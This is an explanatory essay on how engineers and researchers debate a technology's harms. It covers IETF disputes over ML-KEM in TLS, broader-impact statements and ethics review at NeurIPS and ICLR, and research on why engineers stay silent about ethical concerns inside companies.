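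In his essay on the Snowden disclosures, Farrell complains that engineers are much less annoyed by legal tracking when their own employers do it. RFC 7258 also covers commercial monitoring, but he thinks the technical community hasn't treated it that way. He also gives a more innocent explanation, which is that an internet protocol can't stop a company from passing on data it has already received.

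### A technical objection that failed

A dispute over encryption in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a technical objection isn't always enough to change a standard. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that TLS has long used to agree on keys. ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, should resist such a computer. TLS can use ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve method, so that a spy has to break both. A draft for using it alone, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Deirdre Connolly, 2026), divided the TLS working group.

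The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects that other systems received considerable analysis before somebody broke them, and that including the older method adds almost no overhead. If ML-KEM fails, a spy could read every conversation that it alone had protected. Bernstein (2026) lists 22 people who objected in one round of comments that February. Viktor Dukhovni replies in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Dukhovni, 2026) that the document only gives a stable description to people who have already chosen to use ML-KEM alone.

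The chairs had decided in April 2025, after two weeks and about 40 emails, that the group should adopt the draft. Bernstein appealed. The steering group found that its security directors had followed the process in handling his complaint, but declined to rule directly on the adoption (*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, IESG, 2025). It then asked for a separate evaluation, which supported the chairs' decision, according to the IETF (2025).

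The first call for final comments ended that December without consensus to publish. After a third call, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among earlier participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, and they declined to release more detail. The emails were public, so anyone could read the objections, but nobody could reproduce the chairs' fraction. Citing a fraction was also odd, because the process is supposed to weigh objections instead of counting people.

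By 17 September the draft was waiting for final editing before publication. The objectors had won some changes to the text, including a warning about random numbers and a clear statement that the IETF takes no position on whether ML-KEM alone is suitable. The document will be informational, while the IESG has approved the hybrid as a proposed standard. Both sides agreed that a flaw in ML-KEM would be harmful, but they disagreed about how much weight to give that risk and whether publishing a method means endorsing it.

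Another IETF group has struggled with an even less technical question. In January 2025, it began work on a way for publishers to signal how AI models may use their content. Engineers can define such a signal precisely, but publishers and AI companies have to agree on what it should mean. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the response to the group's first call for final comments as "not one we anticipated". The group then removed many contentious terms, but Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (August 2026) still warned that the draft didn't reflect consensus.

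### People who never join the list

Critics of these forums say they exclude most of the people affected. About 50 people wrote to the Raven list on a question that concerned everyone who would make a call over the internet. Taking part requires technical knowledge and plenty of time. This exclusion matters more in a standards body than in a forum used only for debate, because engineers have no public mandate.

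Resnick's partial reply is that objections are judged on their content, so a chair must address a serious one even if it comes from an outsider who then stops participating. By the same rule, a company can't win by having a hundred employees send emails. Specialists can also represent people who don't take part. Staff from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, worked at the IETF before 2013, and a research group there has studied how protocols affect human rights since 2015.

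But an outsider has to know the discussion is happening and describe the harm in terms engineers will recognise. Badii, who belongs to the research group, says that even engineers can't always predict how a protocol will affect people's rights. She proposes studying those effects for each protocol, along with the laws and markets that determine whether anyone uses it.

Some of the people missing from the list would not ask for more privacy. Opponents of DNS over HTTPS argue that encrypting lookups makes it harder to protect children online and harder for police to obtain data. A parent whose filter reads those lookups may not learn of the change until the filter stops working.

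## Should researchers have to discuss harms when they publish?

Much of the technology in a product like the shop camera starts as published research, often years before a company or standards group takes it up. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers assess it in a process called peer review. In 2018 twelve computing researchers from the Future of Computing Academy, a new group within the ACM, proposed that reviewers should make authors discuss the harm their work might do.

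*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which began as a blog post, asks reviewers to require that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors already predict that their work will save time or money, and reviewers let them, so reviewers can also ask them to predict harms to the same standard. Hecht and colleagues compare the current practice to doctors writing only about the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects.

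Authors would have to cite research or reputable journalism to support their claims. To decide which harms are "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested starting with any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss new harms and give popular fears more space than problems journalists haven't noticed.

One of their examples is a team that wants public money for robots to help older and disabled people at home. The team promises lower costs and less repetitive work for carers. It doesn't mention that more than a million Americans work in home care and might lose their jobs, or that some of them would pay for the research through their taxes. Under the proposed rule, reviewers would reject the application unless it discussed job losses. The team would also have to argue that the robots would do more good than harm, or explain what further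 work would make that true.

Hecht and colleagues were more lenient with papers than with grants. They thought a conference should publish a rigorous paper even if everyone agreed that it would do more harm than good. They wanted employers to consider a researcher's choice of projects when hiring and promoting instead.

### "Engineers are not philosophers"

The proposal set off a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* quotes a commenter who wrote that "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role", because they don't have the tools for it.

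Axios also quotes Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student in Sydney, as saying that researchers can't control the "bad guys" who misuse new technology. Zheng worked on re-identification, which tracks a person from one camera to another. It could help a government watch everyone or a mother find a lost child. Zheng was right that researchers can't control misuse, but the proposal was only that they describe it. City officials deciding whether to buy such cameras would want to know about both uses.

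Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had already started doing what the proposal asked. At a conference, a member of the military told him he was excited to use Redmon's image-recognition algorithm on drone footage. In his next paper, Redmon wrote that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped working on computer vision because of its military uses and its effects on privacy, but other people kept improving his algorithm.

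### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader-impact statement covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

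In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors opted out in around 10 percent of all papers and 25 percent of theory papers. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". This is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any word for "positive".

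*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) takes a random sample of 300 statements and sorts the effects they describe by subject. Some subjects are purely technical, such as efficiency. The table shows five that concern society more directly.

| Subject | Statements that raised it | A benefit that authors named | A harm that authors named |
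|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) | More varied data can reduce bias | Genetic risk scores work best for people of European ancestry |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) | Phones can process data without sending it elsewhere | Cheaper devices make surveillance easier |
| Environment | 30 (10%) | Faster methods save energy | Some methods need a lot of energy |
| Jobs and work | 19 (6%) | Workers become more productive | Automated calls could replace community health workers |
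| News and media | 18 (6%) | Software can detect fake news | People can use edited images to mislead |

Neither study counted how many authors named a concrete harm. The figures in the table are upper limits for each subject, because they also count statements that mentioned only a benefit. Job losses, the harm in the care robot example, could have come up in at most about 6 percent of the sample.

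Many statements were too vague to be useful. One research team listed the benefits of its work and then warned that any method of this type "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Others wrote that they foresaw no consequences for society, sometimes copying the sentence that the conference had offered as a model. But some researchers took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

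The conference had given authors little reason to make this effort. It said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, though it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, and found that most had spent less than two hours on the statement. Only 16 percent had sought outside help. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that researchers who have to choose between improving the paper and improving the statement will work on the paper, especially if the statement hardly affects whether the conference accepts the paper.

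### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. According to its organisers, authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The conference now has a checklist on which authors indicate, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harm to society. They can put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counts towards the page limit, so it leaves less room for the results.

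The National Academies' 2022 report supports part of this change. It advises funders not to require a separate ethics section in grant proposals, because such a section treats ethics as an add-on. It also recommends that conferences leave room for ethical discussion within a paper's normal length. The disadvantage of the change is that researchers can no longer collect and compare statements, as Ashurst and colleagues did with 1,898 of them.

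The checklist is still compulsory. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. This year, NeurIPS (2026) started requiring people who submit datasets to include "responsible AI" information in a standard file.

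A checklist answer can be as one-sided as a statement. The current question covers both positive and negative effects, but in its explanation, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) mentions only a positive impact on scientific discovery. One paper doesn't show how common such answers are.

NeurIPS also sends a paper to ethics reviewers if an ordinary reviewer flags an ethical concern. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest changes. They cannot reject a paper, but the conference's chairs can in extreme cases. In 2021 the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted several others.

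### What happens after a flag

In 2022 the National Academies recommended that conferences, journals and funders assess how well researchers deal with the ethical and social effects of their work. The Academies acknowledged that there was "little if any empirical data" on whether such measures would work, and asked funders to support tests of them.

The most direct evidence since then comes from a rival conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethics. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew a lot. The team then looked for later public versions of flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.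 It found 446 and compared the old and new versions by hand:

- In 217 papers (49 percent), the authors had made no visible change related to the concern.
- In 153 (34 percent), they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a passage about limitations.
- In 76 (17 percent), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or asking for consent.

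Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of these were missing from the later version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably hope that the next conference's reviewers wouldn't mention it. The team invited 25 researchers to explain their decisions, but only three agreed. One called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

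These results suggest that flags rarely redirect research, but they don't prove that flags fail 83 percent of the time. Some of the flags may have been mistaken. The study leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers, and can't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. It also doesn't show how often authors ignore technical criticism after a rejection, which would be a useful comparison. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

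Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flags, and that ethics review take place before the experiments are finished. By the time researchers submit a paper on matching faces in poor light, for example, they have already collected the photographs and trained the system.

Funders can step in earlier. Stanford University's institute for AI research, which the National Academies cite as an example, asks applicants to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the institute doesn't release the money until the process is complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed this review, reported in 2021 that 58 percent of the researchers they surveyed felt it had influenced the design of their project. That figure isn't directly comparable with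 the 17 percent at ICLR, because it is based on what researchers told the people who ran the review. But advice plausibly has more effect when researchers still need the money and haven't yet done the work.

The National Academies also want researchers to report ethical problems that come up during a project. The Academies acknowledge that young researchers may fear losing future grants if they do, and say funders should respond with guidance and without judgement.

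### Why researchers seldom think ahead

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 said considering unintended consequences was important, but none did it as a regular part of their research. They mostly thought about consequences when a form required it, or after something had happened. Eighteen had seen their own work have unintended effects.

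The researchers' universities rewarded them for publishing quickly, and they knew of no standard procedure for anticipating harm. Many assumed that someone else was doing it. Some relied on their university's institutional review board, which checks that experiments treat their participants properly, although under American rules these boards are not supposed to consider a project's wider effects on society. Students trusted their advisers to notice problems, while some professors thought students had learned to do so in ethics courses. One researcher had worked on a project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and reasoned that this was more or less why the funders were paying for it.

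Several of those interviewed wanted examples of past mistakes to learn from. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built *BLIP*, a website that provides such examples by using a language model to find and summarise harms reported in technology magazines. Nine researchers listed an average of 6.1 harms in their own field from memory, then added 3.9 by searching the web, and finally another 7.0 with BLIP.

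The test was small, the team recruited participants partly through personal contacts, and participants spent longer on BLIP than on either of the other steps. Finding harms in a catalogue is also easier than working out what a new method might do. Still, the order of the steps should have put BLIP at a disadvantage, since participants had already given the obvious answers before they reached it.

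In a second test, six doctoral students used BLIP to think about their own projects and found about eight relevant articles each in 13 minutes. One read that voice assistants might reduce creativity by personalising too much, and decided that their team should think harder about a similar feature. But only three of the six agreed that they would use BLIP for future projects, which suggests that researchers need a reason to spend time on harms even when a tool makes it easier.

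More recent interviews suggest that the problem persists. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked what users might learn from their systems about "normal" communication, which matters to autistic people because others often judge them by such norms. The question is specialised, so missing it doesn't prove carelessness, but a colleague with different experience might have raised it.

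### Training, box-ticking and chilled research

The Hacker News commenter was right that many engineers lack training. One new professor told Do and colleagues that he felt responsible for considering consequences but "incredibly ill-equipped" to do it. This is a good reason to provide examples and expert advice, as the National Academies recommend, but a weaker reason to let authors say nothing. They could at least report that their face-matching software makes more mistakes in poor light, and let others judge what that means for shops.

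Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to write boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than never mentioning harm. The 2020 statements make this doubtful, since readers learn nothing about a paper from a sentence that would fit any paper. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) defends the statements despite such problems, partly because they can serve as a layman's guide to new technology. Only specific statements can do that, such as the one about health workers who might lose their jobs to automated calls.

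Another worry is that the requirement will discourage useful research. An author who honestly describes a serious harm gives a hostile reviewer something to attack, while a competitor who writes "not applicable" doesn't. NeurIPS has tried to prevent this by telling reviewers to reward candour and by reserving rejection for extreme cases. The objection applies more strongly to the 2018 proposal, which protects the paper but would let a hiring committee penalise its author for choosing "anti-social" projects. Committees would disagree about which projects those are, as engineers have about weapons research.

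Researchers sometimes drop a project for ethical reasons. One student told Do and colleagues that an adviser had turned down an idea because people could use it for harm. Whether such a decision is too cautious or shows good judgement depends on the idea, and nobody has measured how much valuable work these decisions prevent. Employers can also influence what gets published. In 2020, 39 percent of NeurIPS papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and employees often need their company's approval to publish.

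### Does a statement start a debate?

A broader-impact statement is public, but it becomes part of a debate only if somebody answers it. At NeurIPS, reviewers can challenge what the authors say about harm, and the conference publishes the reviews and the authors' replies if it accepts the paper. But the discussion is brief, and the reviewers are anonymous.

Ethics reviews are the exchanges most likely to concern harm, but they are harder to see. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that it doesn't publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged, and that researchers whose papers are accepted can decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects researchers from public criticism over concerns that may be mistaken, but other engineers can't learn from the arguments unless the researchers agree to publish them.

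Pang (2024) argues in *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* that conferences also ask for ethics statements too late for researchers to change course. Pang wants whole research teams to discuss consequences regularly, starting when they choose the problem. These discussions could change a project more than a statement can, but outsiders wouldn't hear them.

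The National Academies suggest that conferences and journals consider a way to discuss a paper's ethical effects after publication, as some behavioural science journals do by inviting and printing comments. An engineer whose customers had started swapping lists of faces could then reply to the paper behind the matching software, and its authors could answer her. Similar discussions already happen informally. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that she changed her research topic because people commenting on Reddit about a video of her research raised something she hadn't thought about.

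## What keeps engineers silent inside organisations?

Researchers who submit a paper at least have to answer a checklist question about harm. Most practitioners build products that no outsider reviews, so a debate can start only if one of them raises a doubt with colleagues. Many of them do have doubts. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey by researchers in Oslo in which over half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret may come long after launch, so the survey doesn't show how many objected while the project could still be changed.

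Only one engineer on a camera team has noticed that the test photographs contained few dark-skinned faces. She could mention it at Monday's meeting, but she might stay silent for several ordinary reasons.

### What everyone knows and nobody mentions

Organisational silence is a shared habit of withholding concerns because speaking up seems useless or risky. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management, set out a theory of it in 2000. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace the habit to the people in charge:

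1. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and many assume that staff are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of health.
2. They therefore seldom ask for opinions, and they react badly to bad news.
3. Employees compare notes and conclude that objecting is dangerous or pointless.
4. Managers hear no objections and take this for agreement.

Employees can easily come to believe, wrongly, that criticism will hurt their careers. Suppose someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason. As the story spreads, colleagues conclude that critics don't get promoted, and a new manager who wants criticism may not hear any for a long time.

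Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and 26 of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the problem and were keeping quiet too. Of all 40, 30 percent feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, 27.5 percent feared damaging relationships, 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion.

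People worried about their reputation at least as much as about dismissal, because colleagues may stop sharing information with someone known for being difficult, and stop helping with their projects. An engineer who needs others to review her code could suffer in the same way.

The 40 participants were part-time business students, many of them in finance and consulting, and only a fifth mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The study also can't show how often people stay silent, because it counts anyone who had done so once. But the reasons for staying silent would plausibly weigh more heavily when the harm falls on outsiders. If the camera engineer gets the photographs replaced, shoppers she will never meet benefit, while she faces any repercussions.

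### Somebody else's part of the system

Programmers divide large systems into modules, parts that others can use without knowing what goes on inside them. David Parnas, who later resigned from the missile-shield panel, called this "information hiding" in a classic 1972 account. The practice lets hundreds of people work on one program without everyone having to understand all of it.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that dividing AI development along a supply chain encourages engineers to avoid facing the consequences of one another's work. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought people earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

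One interviewee who built general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demonstration from other people's components. He did not take full responsibility for the components, and thought any bias in the translations was ultimately a matter for the client who used them. A third worked much closer to the users, leading a team that made virtual-reality software for defence companies. He was glad that program managers dealt with customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

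The shop camera could have a similar history. A university researcher publishes a way to match faces, volunteers add it to a free software library, the camera company builds a product on it, and an installer adapts that product for the supermarket. Information gets lost at each handover as well as responsibility, which adds to the problem of many hands. The researcher may know that the method works badly on dark-skinned faces and say so in the documentation, but the supermarket's guards won't read it.

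*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which responsibility is diluted across companies. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds the same dilution among the teams and management levels of a single organisation.

Some of the engineers did act. One team removed parts of its tools to make it harder for customers to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which determines whose face it is. Another interviewee watched a client's videos of garment workers, supplied for what the client called "object tracking". The workers' day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and she worried that the software would count their rests as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. The delay worked, but the team made no argument that another supplier could learn from.

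Interviews with 27 people can't show that modular software causes the attitude. The Twente scientists researching uranium and plastics weren't writing modules, yet they also said that users decide what becomes of a technology. Modularity may just give software engineers a respectable version of an old excuse. It does make the excuse easier to believe, because good programming practice requires people to leave each other's modules alone.

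### The pay cheque and the visa

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners in 2022 about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. They left "ethical" undefined. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, but the subject of a concern seems to have mattered less than how much of the business it called into question.

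One engineer reported a possible error in simulations of construction cranes. The company was nervous about recent crane accidents, so it investigated and found a data entry mistake. In another job, the same engineer had to write software that rounded down map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested answering "maybe" for properties near a boundary and checking them further. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. At a payday lender, another engineer didn't see how he could raise his objection, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

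Some practitioners could take these risks more easily than others. Respondents said that savings, low debts and having nobody to support made it easier to act, and one interviewee had just received life insurance money after his father's death. An interviewee said that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie a skilled worker to an employer, may have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country. After another interviewee raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told him that his career there was pretty much over.

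Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One interviewee said that working remotely had made it easier to care less about his manager's opinion.

These practitioners volunteered through social media, programming forums and a meetup, so their answers can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest that even when a debate is open to everyone, engineers with savings and citizenship are more likely to speak because they risk less. A colleague without citizenship could lose her right to stay in the country. Organisers who count only those who speak may therefore mistake the views of secure, senior staff for those of the whole company.

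One interviewee thought engineers as a group had less excuse. Every software developer he knew had work during the 2008 financial crisis, so he believed they had a duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics". This is a fair point about people who can change jobs easily, but it is little help to those who can't.

### Nobody's job, and nobody's decision

Even an engineer whose job is secure has little reason to speak up if nobody at the company has the job of responding. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, reports interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267 about what they needed to make their products fairer. Gogoll's *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises the main barriers in that study as organisational: responsibility was unclear, practitioners had limited rights to decide, and fairness fitted badly into existing ways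 of working. The study didn't examine why people kept quiet, but these barriers would give them a reason to.

Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer who had been asked to complete an ethics assessment but was unsure whether he was entitled to answer questions about the wider business. Another interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished engineers had been able to take part in it.

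Speaking up may also achieve very little. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a user-experience specialist whose company sold software to large organisations. She learned that one client was involved in harming migrant families and wanted help with its installation. She and a colleague drafted a letter saying that the work violated their values. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive essentially told them to do their jobs, because otherwise anyone could stop work over personal values, which he called "a can of worms". The company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

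The executive had a point, since a company can hardly function if every employee can veto any customer. But he could have refused the veto and still debated whether the company should serve such clients. Francine avoided the work, but no one answered the question she had raised.

Competition can similarly weaken a company's official reviewers. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight exists but has little influence on decisions. This can happen in a company that made its promises sincerely, unlike "ethics washing", which is meant to impress outsiders. Deadlines shorten, reviewers can no longer escalate disputes, and responsibility is split among legal, product and safety departments. If a review takes three weeks and the launch is in two, the reviewers can only comment on a decision that others have already made.

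Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements and published reports on disputes rather than new interviews. All four companies compete intensely, so the comparison can't show whether oversight works better where competition is weaker. It also can't easily distinguish a concern that managers ignored from one they considered and rejected.

### Engineers who don't see a problem

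Some engineers stay silent because they don't think the question concerns them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, collected new data on this in one technology organisation. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions, and interviewed governance staff and data scientists. ("RAI" is responsible AI, the industry's name for work on making AI fair, safe and accountable.)

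One organisation's governance team had produced templates, training and step-by-step instructions, which the data scientists mostly ignored. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. The data scientists saw the subject as paperwork, so nobody had to intimidate them into silence.

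Nahar and colleagues thought that familiar news stories about biased algorithms no longer made much impression, so they had a language model write surprising stories about the kind of system each practitioner worked on. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Only one employee, David, uses the accessible lift, so the software gives it low priority, and he is trapped in it for hours.

In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. The study measured what people noticed during an exercise, not whether they later raised anything with a manager. Although invented stories could also draw attention to vivid harms that are unlikely to happen, they reached people whom the templates had not.

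Gogoll's account, which is conceptual and reports no new data, describes three barriers to raising an ethical concern and having it taken seriously. First, the facts are spread among different people, so an engineer knows how the software behaves while a product manager knows who will use it. Second, engineers may not recognise that a fact matters ethically. If a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, a programmer may see only a sensible choice about speed. Third, colleagues may discount an engineer's concern about privacy because they trust her only on technical matters such as storage.

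The camera engineer could easily face all three obstacles. She knows about the photographs but not which shops will use the system. She may record the photographs as a "data quality" issue, and if she then calls the camera unfair, the product manager may think that this is outside her job.

### A game called "What Could Go Wrong?"

A licence to critique is a team member's sense of being allowed to question the purpose or effects of the team's work. The idea comes from research on environmental standards in companies, in which Christensen and colleagues found that a list of approved concerns can make all other concerns seem out of place. They thought companies had to create the licence deliberately.

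*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied what gives people this licence in discussions of AI. Companies seldom let outsiders watch such discussions, so the researchers asked existing teams to play a card game and then compare it with their normal work. The 16 players came from three corporate teams and, for contrast, one group of activists campaigning on police and prison technology. One corporate team worked on AI that observes and helps factory workers, another advised its company on ethics, and the third built and evaluated features for a media streaming company.

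The game resembles party games such as Apples to Apples. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that name a kind of user or an event, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts", and the group discusses what might happen. One player leads the discussion and picks the winning card. Each team played for 90 minutes, and the researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually.

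The players said the main limit at work was "scope". They could discuss how to build a product more easily than whether to build it, and measurable, fixable harms got more attention than diffuse ones. When someone brought up the climate impact of large language models, for instance, colleagues answered that management had told them to use the models. Calling an issue "out of scope" ends the discussion without anyone having to argue that it is unimportant.

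What people were willing to say also depended on who was in the room. During the game, one player talked about the surveillance software on employees' laptops, which she wouldn't have brought up in front of managers. Another had heard that she was "too negative at work", and was saving her disagreements for the things she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer seemed wrong, his 20 years at the company made her wonder whether she was the one who was mistaken.

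One team played with its manager present, and its members said they felt free to speak. This was the team that advised on ethics, so raising problems was part of its job. A manager's presence may inhibit people less when the company pays them to criticise.

The cards prompted players to bring up things they normally wouldn't. The "Random crashes" card led one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them about it.

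The players had spoken freely because nothing depended on what they said, and they doubted that this openness would last once they returned to real projects. One had seen it disappear in earlier training with invented cases, where people became defensive as soon as they turned to their own projects and worried about making them look bad. Another expected resistance if companies made the exercise compulsory before a launch, because staff would treat it as a checklist.

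The game helped players find out what their colleagues thought. One said it had shown her "who my allies are in this fight". Before playing, another had avoided discussing job losses with teammates because she assumed they weren't interested. Two engineers who know they share a worry can raise it together, which makes it harder to dismiss either as a lone complainer.

The evidence for both effects is thin. The researchers relied on what players expected and remembered, and didn't follow the players' later projects to see whether anyone used a new alliance or changed a product. Several players already worked on ethics, so ordinary product teams may start with less freedom to raise concerns than these players had.

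### Rules against politics at work

Google once encouraged debate among its staff, but on 23 August 2019 it published guidelines that discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). The company was also creating a team of moderators for its internal message boards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn't Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019). Business Insider reported that employees could flag a post as inappropriate or confidential with one click. They could still discuss pay, hours and working conditions because local laws protect such discussions (Engadget, 2019).

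In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that the company would not debate political causes or candidates unrelated to its work, and offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed. About 60 people, or 5 percent of the staff, accepted.

Employers say such rules protect focus, cohesion and confidentiality. Google's guidelines stated that employees' main responsibility was to do the work they were hired for. A spokeswoman quoted by HR Dive said there had been "a year of increased incivility" on internal platforms and that employees wanted clearer rules.

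The argument from focus is a better reason to avoid spending an afternoon on a presidential election than to avoid questions about the company's own product. Deciding how long a face stays on the list, for example, is part of the camera team's work. Armstrong allowed for this by limiting his announcement to causes unrelated to work. But many questions are both political and about a product, including Francine's objection to a client. An engineer who can't tell whether a question counts as work has to guess, and if Morrison and Milliken are right, the stories she hears at the office will make her guess too cautiously.

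Employers concerned about cohesion are right that open argument can silence people too. In January 2019 Facebook issued rules against bullying by employees who were trying to change colleagues' minds about politics or religion. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, a Facebook engineer had resigned a few months earlier over what he described as an atmosphere that attacked conservative views. One respondent to the survey by Widder, Zhen and colleagues was wary of discussing ethics with coworkers because this could make the workplace hostile. A rule against insults may therefore bring more people into a debate.

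Banning political discussion can also divide a company. In April 2021 the small software firm Basecamp banned it on its internal system after staff argued about an old list of customers' names that some employees found funny. That argument was partly about the company's own conduct, so the ban covered more than outside politics. About a third of the staff left. The staff who stayed at Basecamp or Coinbase may well have got on better afterwards, but nobody has compared similar companies with and without such rules.

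Confidentiality is a good reason not to post a customer's plans where thousands of employees can read them. Internal posts leak, and people may mistake an engineer's guess for the company's position. These concerns justify leaving out names and technical details, but not banning the topic.

### Reporting channels and ethics staff

Morrison and Milliken advise companies to let employees report concerns anonymously and to reward those who bring bad news. Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American companies whose staff used these channels more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Better-run companies might have both busier channels and fewer lawsuits, so the channels may not explain the whole difference.

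Such channels mostly collect reports of misconduct, and the camera could be legal. Anonymity also gives people little protection in a small team. If only one of the eight engineers has examined the test photographs, her manager will know who sent the report. A report can get a fault corrected, but colleagues can't debate it because it is private.

Ethics staff have time to examine a product and a recognised reason to ask awkward questions, but having them can lead everyone else to stop asking. One of the card players said ethical issues weren't his job because "we have people that do that", while others on his team thought this division of work was a serious problem.

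Ethics specialists often have little power. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), an opinion piece drawing on its author's experience, they usually review a system long after someone senior has decided to build it for a certain client, and often can't refuse that client. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied AI ethics workers inside technology companies and found that these workers struggled to get attention when everyone was working towards a product launch, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on.

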